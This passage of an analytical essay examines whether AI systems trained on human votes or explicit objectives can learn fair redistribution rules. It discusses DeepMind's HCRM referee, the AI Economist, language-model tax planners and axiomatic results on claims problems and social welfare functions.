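HCRM's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule depended heavily on the endowments. HCRM won 64.5% of the votes when all four players had 10 coins, and 54.5% when the tail players had 6 or 8. When the tail players had only 2 or 4, it won 47.4%, and there was no reliable difference between the two rules.

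This pattern fits poorly with the claim that the system learned something new about fairness. When everyone has the same endowment, sharing in proportion to the fraction contributed is the same as sharing in proportion to coins contributed. The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules then pay identical amounts, and there is no unequal starting luck to correct. HCRM did best against the liberal egalitarian rule in this condition and had no lead over it where starting luck mattered most.

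Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that HCRM won when players started with equal amounts because it paid generous contributors more than their coins had earned. Presumably this helped players who knew nothing about the referee learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile. If so, much of HCRM's advantage came from teaching people to cooperate. That is useful, but it doesn't settle what Ben is owed when he starts with less than Ana.

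#### Simulated rational players

Koster and colleagues also tested whether they needed human data. They trained a second referee on simulated players who adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings, then had 736 people vote between the two referees. HCRM won 57.2% of the vote overall. With equal endowments it won 47.9%, which was not reliably different from an even split.

With unequal endowments, the rival referee paid mostly the three tail players and neglected the head player. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less and undermined what had looked like a good way to win three votes out of four. Suppose Ana has 10 coins, the other three players have 4 each, and everyone contributes everything. A referee that gave Ana nothing could pay the others 11.7 coins each, but only 6.4 each once she stopped contributing. So a referee trained on poor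 predictions of human behaviour can fail even by its own standard. This experiment is good evidence that data from real people helped.

#### Human referees

In the last experiment, Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Each group of new players had endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and played once under a human referee and once under HCRM. According to the preprint, the researchers delayed HCRM's decisions to match human reaction times, so that players wouldn't favour it for being faster.

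HCRM won 62.4% of the votes against human referees, although the referees could remember how players had behaved in earlier rounds and HCRM had no record of those rounds. The referees responded less than HCRM did to what players contributed. They were more reluctant to give the head player a low payout, and they gave the tail players too little credit for contributing a large part of a small endowment.

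The human referees had played only three practice games of ten rounds before a short refresher, while HCRM had trained on millions of simulated games. The referees were also working for votes, so the experiment compares skill at winning votes. We don't know how they would have divided the money if the researchers had asked them to be fair.

### Does the learned rule belong to a philosophy?

HCRM gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their endowment. Koster and colleagues say it doesn't fit any specific philosophy of distributive justice and combines ideas from across the political spectrum. Tacchetti and colleagues describe it as a progressive policy based on opportunity that also tends to punish free riders sternly.

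HCRM is a neural network, so its rule doesn't come as a short formula, but a simple formula can give a feel for how it differs from the liberal egalitarian rule. Suppose the referee cubes each player's fraction before dividing the fund:

$$y_i = rC \times \frac{\rho_i^3}{\sum_j \rho_j^3}$$

The power of 3 is an illustration, not an estimate of what HCRM does. In the round where Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan give fractions of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the liberal egalitarian rule pays 4.4, 8.8, 4.4 and 0. The cubed version pays about 1.8, 14.1, 1.8 and 0. If Cleo also contributed her other 2 coins, her payout would rise from 1.8 to 9.8, and more than half of that gain would come out of Ben's payout. Koster and colleagues report in the preprint that HCRM likewise gives players a strong incentive to compete to contribute more.

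A sceptic could say that this is still liberal egalitarianism. Dworkin wanted to correct for luck while leaving people responsible for their choices, and the liberal egalitarian rule already pays Dan nothing because he contributed nothing. A referee can therefore punish free riders without borrowing from the other end of the political spectrum, and HCRM just does so more harshly.

But the harshness is hard to justify on liberal egalitarian grounds. Cleo gave half as large a share of her endowment as Ben did, and under the cubed rule she gets an eighth of what he gets. Someone who holds people responsible for their choices might say that she deserves half as much as Ben, but it is hard to see why she would deserve only an eighth. A more natural defence is that a steep reward persuades people to contribute, which makes the fund larger for everyone.

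Koster and colleagues are probably right that HCRM doesn't match any of the standard theories exactly, but the part that doesn't match may be a way of raising contributions rather than a new idea about justice. The votes don't show which it is, because each player chose between two packages, each combining a fund size with a way of dividing the fund. A player who liked the larger fund but thought the split unfair couldn't vote for the fund without also voting for the split.

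### Majority tyranny

Koster and colleagues raise the most familiar objection themselves. A system that maximises votes may favour the many at the expense of the few, which political theorists call the "tyranny of the majority". They reply that the problem is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as in real income distributions. In DeepMind's announcement, they say they ensured that the disadvantaged players were the majority.

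This reply already depends on a view of fairness, because it assumes that a majority is less worrying when the minority is rich. Many people would agree, but a libertarian would say that Ana, whose coins the others want to share, is the person who needs protection.

Two better reasons explain why Ana fared reasonably well. Training rewarded the number of votes rather than the number of elections won, so her vote was still worth winning after the referee had secured the other three. She could also keep her coins, and the experiment with simulated rational players showed how much the others could lose if she did.

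A poor minority wouldn't have the second protection. Suppose instead that Ana, Ben and Cleo each have 10 coins, Dan has 2, and everyone contributes everything. The fund is 51.2 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule pays everyone 12.8, while the libertarian rule pays the three richer players 16 each and Dan 3.2. If people vote for whichever rule pays them more, the libertarian rule wins by three votes to one. Dan can't do much about it by withholding all his coins, because a referee who ignored him could still pay the other three 16 each.

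Some of the groups that the virtual players learned from had other endowments, such as 10, 9, 8 and 3. But in the simulated games that trained HCRM, and in the experiments that tested it, three players had equal endowments and the fourth had at least as much as each of them. If most players had been rich, the same objective might well have produced a rule closer to libertarianism.

A defender could reply that this is how democracy works. A society where most people are well off may vote for less redistribution than one where most are poor, and outsiders have no right to correct it. That position is consistent, but it means the votes show which rule suits a particular group, given how many of its members are rich or poor. Someone who believes that people shouldn't suffer for bad luck will deny that Dan's claim on the fund depends on how many others were unlucky too.

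### Protections for minorities

Koster and colleagues suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the training objective, much as the law does for citizens. The preprint mentions hard or soft constraints that encourage fairness or protect specific groups, though the researchers say they neither advocate nor oppose this. If $m$ is a mechanism, $V(m)$ the votes it is likely to win and $F(m)$ some measure of fairness, a soft constraint would train the system to maximise

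$$V(m) + \lambda F(m),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how many votes the designers would give up for more fairness. A hard constraint would maximise $V(m)$ among mechanisms for which $F(m)$ stays above some minimum. Either way, someone has to define $F$ and choose a number to go with it.

Even modest protections for players can determine which redistribution rules are allowed. Suppose the endowments are again 10, 4, 4 and 4, and everyone contributes everything, so that the fund is 35.2 coins. A guarantee that nobody gets back less than they put in would exclude the liberal egalitarian rule, which pays Ana 8.8 coins for her 10. A guarantee that everyone who contributes all they have gets at least a fifth of the fund, or 7.04 coins, would exclude the libertarian rule, which pays the tail players 6.4 each. Both guarantees sound reasonable, but they protect different people, Ana as an investor and the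 others as people with less to invest. Designers need a view about which losses are unjust to choose between the guarantees or decide how to combine them.

They could also ask the voters to choose the protections. But if a simple majority makes that choice, it decides how far to limit its own power, and Dan is no safer than before. Other procedures might do better, but their designers would have to explain why the procedures are fair.

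So adding protections brings back a theory of fairness, but it can be a fairly limited one. People who disagree about the right payout for Ben may still agree that no one who contributed everything they had should leave with nothing. Designers could impose that minimum and use votes to settle the rest. They would need much less philosophy than someone who writes the whole rule by hand, but they could no longer say that the system had learned fairness from votes alone.

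### Is winning a vote enough?

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the premise that democracies settle disagreements by majority voting. They describe Democratic AI as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and say that democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy. They draw on Joseph Schumpeter, who stressed competition between political leaders, and Robert Dahl, who stressed the organisations through which groups make themselves heard. They also draw on the tradition of deliberative democracy associated with Jürgen Habermas, in which people try to persuade one another by argument and may change their minds.

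The point about leadership is less damaging than it looks, because Koster and colleagues don't propose to let an AI system govern. They present their method as a way to develop policies, and leave elected representatives to decide whether to adopt them.

The lack of deliberation is a more serious problem for the argument. Nobody explained the referees' rules to the players. Ben couldn't tell Ana why his 4 coins should count for more than 4 of hers, and she couldn't answer him. They voted for the referee they preferred after ten rounds with each, but they might have accepted a different rule after hearing the arguments. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that people might have responded differently to a verbal explanation, but add that the result would probably depend on its wording.

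By 2025, several members of the DeepMind team were making the case more cautiously. In *Deep mechanism design*, a perspective article in PNAS, Tacchetti and colleagues still present HCRM as evidence that a system can find a rule people prefer to those researchers devise. But they accept that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, which overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They disclose that seven of the article's nine authors work for Google DeepMind and own stock in its parent company.

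They also say that researchers who train AI on human preferences must decide which groups to sample and which social welfare function to use, which is a formula that ranks outcomes for a group by combining its members' well-being. This is a large concession, because the choice of formula can settle much of the dispute about fairness. Counting one vote per person, for example, ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. If a new rule gives Ben, Cleo and Dan 0.1 coins more each and costs Ana 5, it wins by three votes to one when everyone votes for their own higher payout. It would lose under a formula that adds up the coins. In the 2022 study, researchers didn't have to choose between theories of distributive justice, but they still had to choose how to weigh people's preferences against each other.

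Tacchetti and colleagues suggest improvements, including choosing stakeholders carefully, adopting more sophisticated voting rules, and using machine learning to help select representatives without bias. They also warn that people who know their behaviour will train a mechanism may try to influence the result. The players in 2022 had no such motive, because their votes affected only the rest of their own game. If a government announced that it would train next year's tax rules on this year's behaviour, people would have an obvious reason to behave differently.

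Tacchetti and colleagues also hope that language models will help people reach agreement through discussion as well as voting. Michael Henry Tessler and others at Google DeepMind have built such a system, the Habermas Machine, which writes statements meant to capture a group's shared view. According to Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, the researchers tested it on more than 5,700 people discussing divisive issues such as Brexit and immigration. Participants preferred its statements to those written by people, and the groups became less divided. An article in Communications of the ACM extends the charge of diluting democracy to this system, arguing that it covers only parts of the theories its developers claim to build on.

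The criticism in Noema bears more directly on fairness. By treating agreement as the sign of a successful discussion, the designers chose consensus as the goal before anyone took part. Someone who thinks a good discussion may leave Ana and Ben further apart, but clearer about why they disagree, would have trained the system differently.

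## The view that the planner's objective must be chosen openly

Designers who train a system on votes still have to decide whose votes to count and how to combine them. One response is that they should make these choices in public. A system that learns to redistribute has to maximise something, and whatever it maximises ranks some distributions of income above others. Even total income, which may sound neutral, ranks a rich and very unequal group above a slightly poorer equal one. On this view, designers should write the objective down before training starts, explain which distributions it favours, and let other people argue with it.

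This view gives AI a narrower job than Democratic AI does. People decide how much a coin for Ben matters compared with a coin for Ana. The system works out the factual question of which taxes or payouts do best by that standard once everyone has responded to them.

### Power means

Suppose a planner can choose among three policies for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan. Policy A leaves them with 20, 4, 4 and 4 coins, policy B with 10, 6, 6 and 6, and policy C with 6.5 each. The total shrinks as the policies become more equal, from 32 coins to 28 and then to 26.

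Power means are a family of social welfare functions with one dial, $p$. If $x_i$ is what person $i$ ends up with and $n$ is the number of people, then

$$W_p(x) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ incomes. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest income.

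| Policy | Arithmetic mean ($p=1$) | Geometric mean ($p=0$) | Harmonic mean ($p=-1$) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (20, 4, 4, 4) | **8** | 5.98 | 5 | 4 |
| B (10, 6, 6, 6) | 7 | **6.82** | **6.67** | 6 |
| C (6.5 each) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | **6.5** |

A is best by the arithmetic mean, B by the geometric mean and C by the minimum. The best option changes from A to B as $p$ falls below about 0.53, and from B to C below about −2.5. If the four people voted for whichever option paid them more, C would beat each of the others by three votes to one.

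Few people have an opinion about $p$, but they may have one about welfare weights. A welfare weight is how much one more coin for a given person counts in the objective, and for a power mean it is proportional to $x_i^{\,p-1}$. Under policy A, Ana has five times as much as Ben. An extra coin for Ben therefore counts the same as one for Ana when $p = 1$, five times as much when $p = 0$, and 25 times as much when $p = -1$. We could ask people whether it would be worth taking 4 coins from Ana to give Ben 1. Someone who finds this exactly balanced has $p = 0$, because 16 times 5 is the same as 20 times 4. (Some researchers would rather estimate $p$ from decisions people have already made.)

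Power means use only what people end up with, so the score stays the same if Ben and Dan swap payouts, even if Ben contributed everything he had and Dan contributed nothing. Libertarians and liberal egalitarians would therefore reject every value of $p$. A planner that maximizes a power mean might still adopt the libertarian rule because it encourages people to contribute, but not because anyone deserves the payout. Designers who invite the public to choose $p$ have already decided that contributions don't matter in themselves, and they should say so.

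### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), at Salesforce Research and Harvard University, built an early system with an explicit objective. In *The AI Economist*, they trained a planner to set income taxes in a small simulated economy. Workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, and more skilled builders earn more coins per house. The planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each tax year, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

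The researchers call the method two-level because both the workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning. The workers learn to maximise their own utility, which rises with income and falls with labour. The planner learns which taxes raise its objective once the workers have adapted to them. Training is unstable because every change in the tax rates changes which actions are best for the workers, and workers who have not yet learned to act well give the planner misleading results. The researchers therefore trained the workers for 50 million steps without taxes. Then they raised the ceiling on tax rates gradually and kept the planner's choices close to random at first, so that the workers experienced many different taxes before the planner began to optimise.

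#### Two objectives

One of the planner's objectives was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the sum of all incomes, and for $N$ people equality is

$$\text{eq} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini},$$

which is 1 when everyone has the same and 0 when one person has everything. Policy A scores 0.5 × 32 = 16, policy B scores 0.857 × 28 = 24, and policy C scores 1 × 26 = 26. So C comes first, as it does under the minimum.

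The product sounds like an even compromise between two goals, but it simplifies to

$$\text{eq} \times \text{prod} = \sum_i x_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<j}|x_i - x_j|.$$

With four people, each coin counts 2 if it belongs to the poorest person, 4/3 for the next, 2/3 for the next, and nothing for the richest, so Policy A would score 16 whether Ana had 20 coins or 2,000. In a larger group the weights still fall from 2 to 0 in equal steps, and the richest person's income counts only through the taxes that go to others. That view may or may not be defensible, but hardly anyone would guess it from the formula's name. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) still uses the same product as its indicator of social welfare for a newer tax planner.

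The other objective was an average of the workers' utilities, weighted by the inverse of their incomes. Zheng and colleagues call it utilitarian, although utilitarians traditionally count everyone's utility equally. If utility were the number of coins a person has, this objective would be the harmonic mean, and B would rank first. So which of the three simple policies is best can depend on which of the study's two objectives is used.

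#### Results against the Saez formula

The researchers compared their planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate at income $z$ as

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

Here $a$ describes the shape of the income distribution, and $e$ is the elasticity, or how sharply people's incomes fall when taxes rise. $G$ is the average welfare weight on people who earn more than $z$, on a scale where the average for the whole population is 1. If $a = 2$ and $e = 0.25$, the best rate is 55% when $G$ is 0.4 and 29% when $G$ is 0.8. Better data on how people behave can improve the estimates of $a$ and $e$, but someone still has to choose the welfare weights behind $G$.

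In a one-step economy with 100 workers, where the Saez formula's assumptions hold, the learned planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the building economy with four workers, it beat the Saez tax by more than 8% on the inverse-income objective and by more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The formula fell short because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. When taxes on the best builder went up, that builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorer workers who sold those materials earned less. A standard regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the better value in the comparison, so the learned planner's advantage wasn't just due to a badly tuned formula. This is good evidence that training can be a better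 way than a formula to answer the factual part of the question.

The same experiments show how much the choice of objective matters. The Saez tax always beat a simplified version of the US federal income tax on the inverse-income objective, but often did worse on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the planner learned different taxes for the two objectives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the welfare ranking of the AI Economist's taxes depends on which social welfare function the researchers choose.

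#### Simulated workers

The main weakness of the AI Economist is that no people took part. Its workers maximise a formula, and there are only four or ten of them in the building economy. They learned to pay less tax by moving income from one year to another, which nobody had programmed them to do. But they couldn't hide income, leave the country or resent a tax they thought unfair. This kind of gap caused problems in DeepMind's 2022 experiments, where a referee trained on simulated rational players drove human head players to stop contributing.

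Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real-world policy. They also say they can't intuitively explain the taxes their planner chose, which put the highest rates on middle incomes in one setting. Choosing the objective openly therefore doesn't guarantee a tax rule that people can understand.

### A planner that maximises the total

In DeepMind's next large study of redistribution, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested an explicit objective on real people. They trained a planner to maximise the total that players took home, with no term for equality.

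Four players depend on a common pool that starts with 200 coins. In each round the planner hands out coins from the pool, and each player decides how many to keep and how many to send back. Returned coins grow by 40%, but the pool can't hold more than 200 and can't recover from zero. A full pool can last forever if the players together keep about 57 coins a round and return the rest, but each player would earn more in the short run by keeping everything.

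If $e_{i,t}$ is what player $i$ receives in round $t$ and $c_{i,t}$ is what the player sends back, the objective is

$$\sum_t \sum_i (e_{i,t} - c_{i,t}).$$

This ranks outcomes as the arithmetic mean does, so the score is the same whether four players keep about 14 coins each or one player keeps all 57.

As in the 2022 study, the researchers trained the planner on virtual players that imitated people, using data from 537 games. They recruited 640 new participants for the first experiment and assigned 40 groups of four to each of four rules: equal shares, shares in proportion to what each player last sent back, an equal mixture of the two, and the learned planner.

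Under equal shares, people kept too much and the pool usually ran out. Under proportional shares, a player who sent nothing back got nothing in the next round, and then had nothing to send back. In 60% of those games, someone was still playing after 40 rounds, but never all four players. Koster and colleagues report that the learned planner produced a total about 150% greater than proportional shares did. Its Gini coefficient was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for proportional shares. About 65% of its games lasted to the end, and all four players were still active in just over half of those.

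The learned planner typically punished defectors by giving them nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back in. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full.

A planner whose objective did not include equality still produced a fairly equal result, because keeping people in the game increased the total. This only slightly weakens the case for putting equality into every objective, because in another setting the largest total might require one rich person and three poor ones, as in policy A, and the same objective would favour that.

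#### The rule that players preferred

After studying what the planner did, the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitates it. If $R_t$ is the size of the pool, each player receives

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R_t}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

The large exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who sent nothing back in the last round gets 50 coins from a pool of 200, about 15 from a pool of 190, about 4 from a pool of 180, and almost nothing from a pool of 150.

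In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, groups earned about as much in total under the simple rule as under the learned planner, and their earnings were divided more equally. In a third, with 80 groups per rule, groups earned more in total under a retrained planner, but the earnings were again divided less equally than under the simple rule. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again, even though the retrained planner did better on the stated objective.

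This test doesn't isolate a preference for simple rules, because players under the simple rule read an explanation of how it worked, while those under the learned planner read only that it aimed to let all players make as much money as possible. The players' preference could reflect the explanation, the more equal payouts, or both.

But the comparison suggests that publishing the objective may not be enough. Players under the learned planner knew roughly what it was for, and it still wasn't the more popular choice. The description they read also made the objective sound more generous to each player than it was. A planner that maximises the total doesn't try to give every player as much as possible, and it would accept a loss for Dan in exchange for a larger gain for Ana.

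#### The same approach in networks

The allocator that Oin and colleagues trained also produced high cooperation and moderate inequality in simulated networks, though its only objective was to maximise average resources. They warn that this objective doesn't guarantee a low Gini coefficient, since average resources can be high even when inequality is too.

The planner's objective also explains little about how it learned what it did. In eight training runs without help, it never sustained cooperation. It succeeded in seven out of eight when it began by imitating three hand-written rules: equal division, proportional division, and a mixture that depends on the size of the pool, adapted from the DeepMind study. Imitation ended halfway through training, so the final planner could depart from those rules, but it needed them to get started.

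Oin and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule based on the planner's behaviour, which mixes equal shares, proportional shares and letting individuals keep their own pool. The mix depends on local resources and on how many connections an individual has. This rule performed better than the neural network it came from on new networks and over much longer runs. Together with DeepMind's result, this suggests that designers may be able to use training to find a rule and publish a version that people can check.

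### Language models as tax planners

More recent planners use language models, so the objective can be part of a written instruction. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used one small language model to play both the planner and up to 100 workers. Each worker has a written persona and a skill level drawn from US census data. The planner reads how earlier taxes performed and proposes changes to the rates. Its objective is

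$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{z_i},$$

where $u_i$ is a worker's utility and $z_i$ is the worker's income before tax. A unit of utility for someone who earns \$20,000 therefore counts ten times as much as a unit for someone who earns \$200,000.

With the seven US tax brackets, the model's taxes scored 93% higher than the current federal rates. A Saez-style schedule, which the researchers found by searching around the model's solution, scored 114% higher than the federal rates. The paper's abstract claims an improvement over Saez, but the Saez schedules scored higher in its detailed comparisons. The result is still respectable for a model that learned only from text in its prompt.

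If this objective were published, critics would need to see the workers' personas as well as the formula, because the planner's score depends on opinions written into the prompts. In the version with seven brackets, workers lose utility when a language model judges that they are dissatisfied with their taxes. One persona is an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. The researchers set the penalty so that a mismatch of a single bracket halves a worker's utility. Taxing people who resent taxes therefore lowers the planner's score.

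Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with each new set of taxes. An explicit objective at least gives the third worker a fixed weight that the other two can't change by voting.

*Economic World Model* (2026) reports that the same kind of planner chose different policies when given different objectives. The planner, a language model, tried out policies in a simulated economy before choosing one. When its objective was social welfare, it chose higher and more progressive income taxes, which raised welfare by 34% and cut GDP by 11%. When its objective was to build up the pension fund, it raised the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5%. The fund's balance grew by 87% and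 GDP fell by 2.5%. Under the welfare formula, the gain in welfare outweighed the lost GDP. Someone who disagrees has to dispute the formula, so they need to know what it is.

### Welfare weights in markets

Planners can also redistribute by changing how a market works. Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour study this in *Redistribution through Markets* (2021), in a model where people differ in how much they want a good and how much an extra unit of money is worth to them.

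Suppose there is one flat, and Ana would pay 10 coins for it while Ben would pay 6. An economist who counts every coin equally would give it to Ana. But if a coin is worth twice as much to Ben because he is poorer, his gain from the flat counts as 12, more than Ana's 10. Selling Ana the flat for 10 coins and giving Ben the money would be better still, because those coins would count as 20. But a planner usually can't see who is poor, and anyone can claim to be.

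Dworczak and colleagues therefore ask what a planner can infer from how people trade. If sellers as a group are poorer than buyers, the best policy works like a tax. Buyers pay more than sellers receive, and the revenue is divided equally among the sellers. If wealth differs widely among people on the same side, and their trading reveals who is poor, it can be best to control prices and ration the good, even though some of it then goes to people who want it less.

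In this framework, whether price controls are a mistake depends partly on the welfare weights. Economists often criticise price controls as inefficient, but an economist who recommends the free-market price because it maximises total surplus has used equal weights, perhaps without saying so. People who design markets by hand therefore have as much reason to state their objective as people who train AI systems.

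### Does openness make the choice legitimate?

Publishing a formula doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. Suppose a ministry announces that it will set taxes to maximise the geometric mean of incomes. Ana can work out that a coin for her counts a fifth as much as a coin for Ben, and still ask what entitles the ministry to decide that. Announcing the formula in advance is more honest than hiding it, but she hasn't agreed to it.

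Choosing the objective openly may also be less useful if few people can understand the formula. Names such as "utilitarian" and "equality times productivity" don't explain well whom or what the AI Economist's objectives favour. Most taxpayers would have to rely on experts to explain this, and the experts may have their own preferences about redistribution.

A defender can reply that people can at least dispute a stated objective. Anyone with the formula for equality times productivity can show in a few lines of algebra that the richest person's income has zero weight, and can then demand a different formula. "Win as many votes as possible" is also a public objective, but Ana has no comparable number to object to, because the weight on her income depends on how the voters behave. Zheng and colleagues support openness for a similar reason. They recommend that anyone who bases policy on such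 simulations open the code to inspection, and they warn that someone could use a future version of their system to increase inequality and hide this behind the AI's results.

Asking people to agree on a formula might also create avoidable disputes. Ben and Cleo might both accept policy B for different reasons, then argue about whether $p$ should be 0 or −1. They don't need to settle that, because B is the best of the three policies for every $p$ between about −2.5 and 0.53. A designer could publish the range of $p$ for which a policy is best, and people would then need to argue about $p$ only when their disagreement changes what someone is paid.

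I think the reply answers the charge that openness achieves nothing, but not Ana's question about authority. If the ministry can ignore every objection, she learns how it weighs her interests but can do nothing about it. She also needs a way to get the objective changed, and whether she has one depends on who may choose the objective and by what procedure.

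## The view that a fairness principle can be inferred from past decisions

A ministry that publishes its objective still has to explain what entitles it to choose that objective. It could answer that it is adopting a principle that past decisions already follow. Courts, tax offices and welfare programmes have long divided money, and their decisions favour some people over others in fairly regular ways. If researchers can work out that principle, a learned allocator can follow it, and its designers don't have to pick one themselves.

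*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of US health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing schools helped medically vulnerable people but harmed students and parents. The officials presumably had a view about how to weigh these effects, although they never wrote it down as a formula. The paper suggests that inferring that formula from their decisions would let us understand the officials' priorities, and perhaps imitate a successful official's choices in new situations.

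This view is attractive because people often judge cases more confidently than principles. Someone with no opinion about the parameter $p$ in a power mean may be sure that Ben shouldn't leave with nothing. But while an accurate description of what the officials did is enough to understand them, imitating them is justified only if they also decided well.

### When decisions have a formula behind them

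Officials might decide each case on a whim, and then there would be no principle to recover. Young (1987), in *On Dividing an Amount According to Individual Claims or Liabilities*, worked out when there is one for claims problems, where an estate is too small to pay everyone's claim. Let $S(c,E)$ be the payouts that a rule gives for a list of claims $c$ and an estate $E$. In the version that Stovall (2013), in *Asymmetric Parametric Division Rules*, sets out, Young's theorem has three axioms:

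- continuity: if a series of problems $(c^k,E^k)$ approaches $(c,E)$, the payouts $S(c^k,E^k)$ approach $S(c,E)$, so tiny changes never cause sudden jumps;
- symmetry: if $c_i = c_j$, then $S_i(c,E) = S_j(c,E)$;
- bilateral consistency: if $x = S(c,E)$, then for any two people $i$ and $j$, $(x_i,x_j) = S((c_i,c_j),\,x_i+x_j)$. Two people who pool their payouts and apply the rule again get the same amounts as before.

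Many reasonable rules fail the consistency condition. Suppose a judge divides estates by averaging the payouts of the equal awards rule and the proportional rule. With an estate of 200 and claims of 100, 200 and 300, the creditors get 50, 66.7 and 83.3. The third creditor takes the 83.3 and leaves. If the judge then divides the remaining 116.7 between the other two by the same method, they get 48.6 and 68.1. Their claims and the total left for them haven't changed, but the first creditor has lost 1.4. Under the proportional rule, these two would get 33.3 and 66.7 both times.

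Young proved that a rule satisfies all three axioms if and only if it pays each person $f(c_i,\lambda)$, where $f$ is continuous and $\lambda$ is the same for everyone. As $\lambda$ rises, each payout goes from zero to the full claim $c_i$ without ever falling. The judge chooses a $\lambda$ at which the payouts add up to the estate.

Any rule of this kind also maximises a sum with one term per person,

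$$\sum_i U(c_i, x_i),$$

subject to the payouts adding up to the estate and nobody getting more than their claim. To find $U$, take someone with claim $c$ and payout $x$, and look up the setting of $\lambda$ at which they would get $x$. Let the value of one more coin for that person be $-\lambda$. The sum is then largest when everyone's next coin has the same value, which happens when everyone is at the same $\lambda$. (The values may be negative, but the judge has to pay out the whole estate, so only the differences matter.) Under the proportional rule, for example, $x = \lambda c$, so the next coin has value $-x/c$, and adding up these values gives $U = -x^2/2c$.

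| Rule | Payout $f(c,\lambda)$ | The rule makes this sum as small as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $\lambda c$ | $\sum x_i^2/c_i$ |
| Equal awards | $\min(c,\lambda)$ | $\sum x_i^2$ |
| Equal losses | $\max(0,\,c+\lambda)$, with $\lambda \le 0$ | $\sum (c_i-x_i)^2$ |

Suppose a division of payouts is chosen to maximise a sum with one term for each creditor. If two creditors could increase the sum of their own two terms by redividing their joint payout, they would increase the group's total too, so the original division wasn't the best one. Anyone who maximises a sum like this is therefore consistent. Because the judge who averages two rules isn't consistent, no formula of this kind produces the judge's payouts.

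Lensberg (1987), in *Stability and Collective Rationality*, proved a parallel result for bargaining, where a group chooses among combinations of utility levels instead of dividing a sum of money. A solution picks one feasible combination for every bargaining problem. Lensberg assumed that the solution satisfies continuity, Pareto optimality and bilateral stability. Pareto optimality requires that no feasible alternative makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Bilateral stability is the counterpart of consistency. If we hold everyone but two people at the levels the solution gave them, and apply the solution to the smaller problem those two face, they get the same levels as before.

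Any solution that meets these conditions maximises a sum $\sum_i U_i(u_i)$, where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility. For example, the Nash solution maximises the product of people's gains from reaching an agreement, or equivalently the sum of the logarithms of those gains. Because Lensberg didn't assume symmetry, the functions $U_i$ can differ from person to person.

Lensberg's formula contains only the utilities, while Young's also contains the claims. Stovall (2014) showed in *Collective Rationality and Monotone Path Division Rules* that if the formula for a claims problem may depend on the claims only as a limit on what each person can get, the equal awards rule is the only symmetric rule left. So a judge who pays in proportion to claims does maximise something, but the formula already includes the assumption that a larger claim is a reason for a larger payout, so we can't use it to judge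 whether that is a good reason.

### Acting as if one had a theory

These theorems suggest a quick argument against the claim that a machine has learned to redistribute without a theory of fairness. If the machine's rule is continuous, symmetric and consistent, it pays out as if it were maximising a formula, and that formula determines how much each person's next coin is worth. On this argument, any learned allocator that meets these conditions contains a theory of fairness, whatever its designers intended.

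The argument works only if the allocator is consistent, and there is no general reason to expect that. Koster and colleagues trained and tested HCRM on groups of four, so their results don't show how it would redivide money between two of the players. The simple rule that players liked in DeepMind's common-pool study mixes equal and proportional shares, much as the averaging judge does, and would probably fail the same consistency test. The investment game also isn't a claims problem, because no claim limits what a player can receive.

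Even a consistent rule doesn't have a unique formula. The proportional rule minimises $\sum x_i^2/c_i$, but it also minimises $\sum (c_i-x_i)^2/c_i$ and maximises $\sum c_i \log x_i$. The second formula could be read as a concern about how much creditors lose, and the third as a belief that money matters less to people the more they get. All three give the same payouts, so we can't tell from past payouts, however many we have, which reading is right.

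A formula that fits past decisions is also weak evidence of a fairness principle. Stovall's 2013 paper drops the symmetry requirement and shows that a much wider family of rules maximises a sum of individual terms. The family includes rules that pay people in a fixed order until the money runs out. Some of these have a rationale, as when US bankruptcy law puts federal taxes ahead of other debts. But paying creditors in alphabetical order would also maximise such a sum, and few people would call that a theory of fairness.

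People who hold a theory can usually apply it to circumstances their formula doesn't account for. A judge might pay every creditor a third because she thinks they all took the same risk, while a clerk does it because the office spreadsheet has a column for percentages. They make identical payouts until someone finds out that one creditor already knew the company was failing. Only the judge then has a reason to treat that creditor differently.

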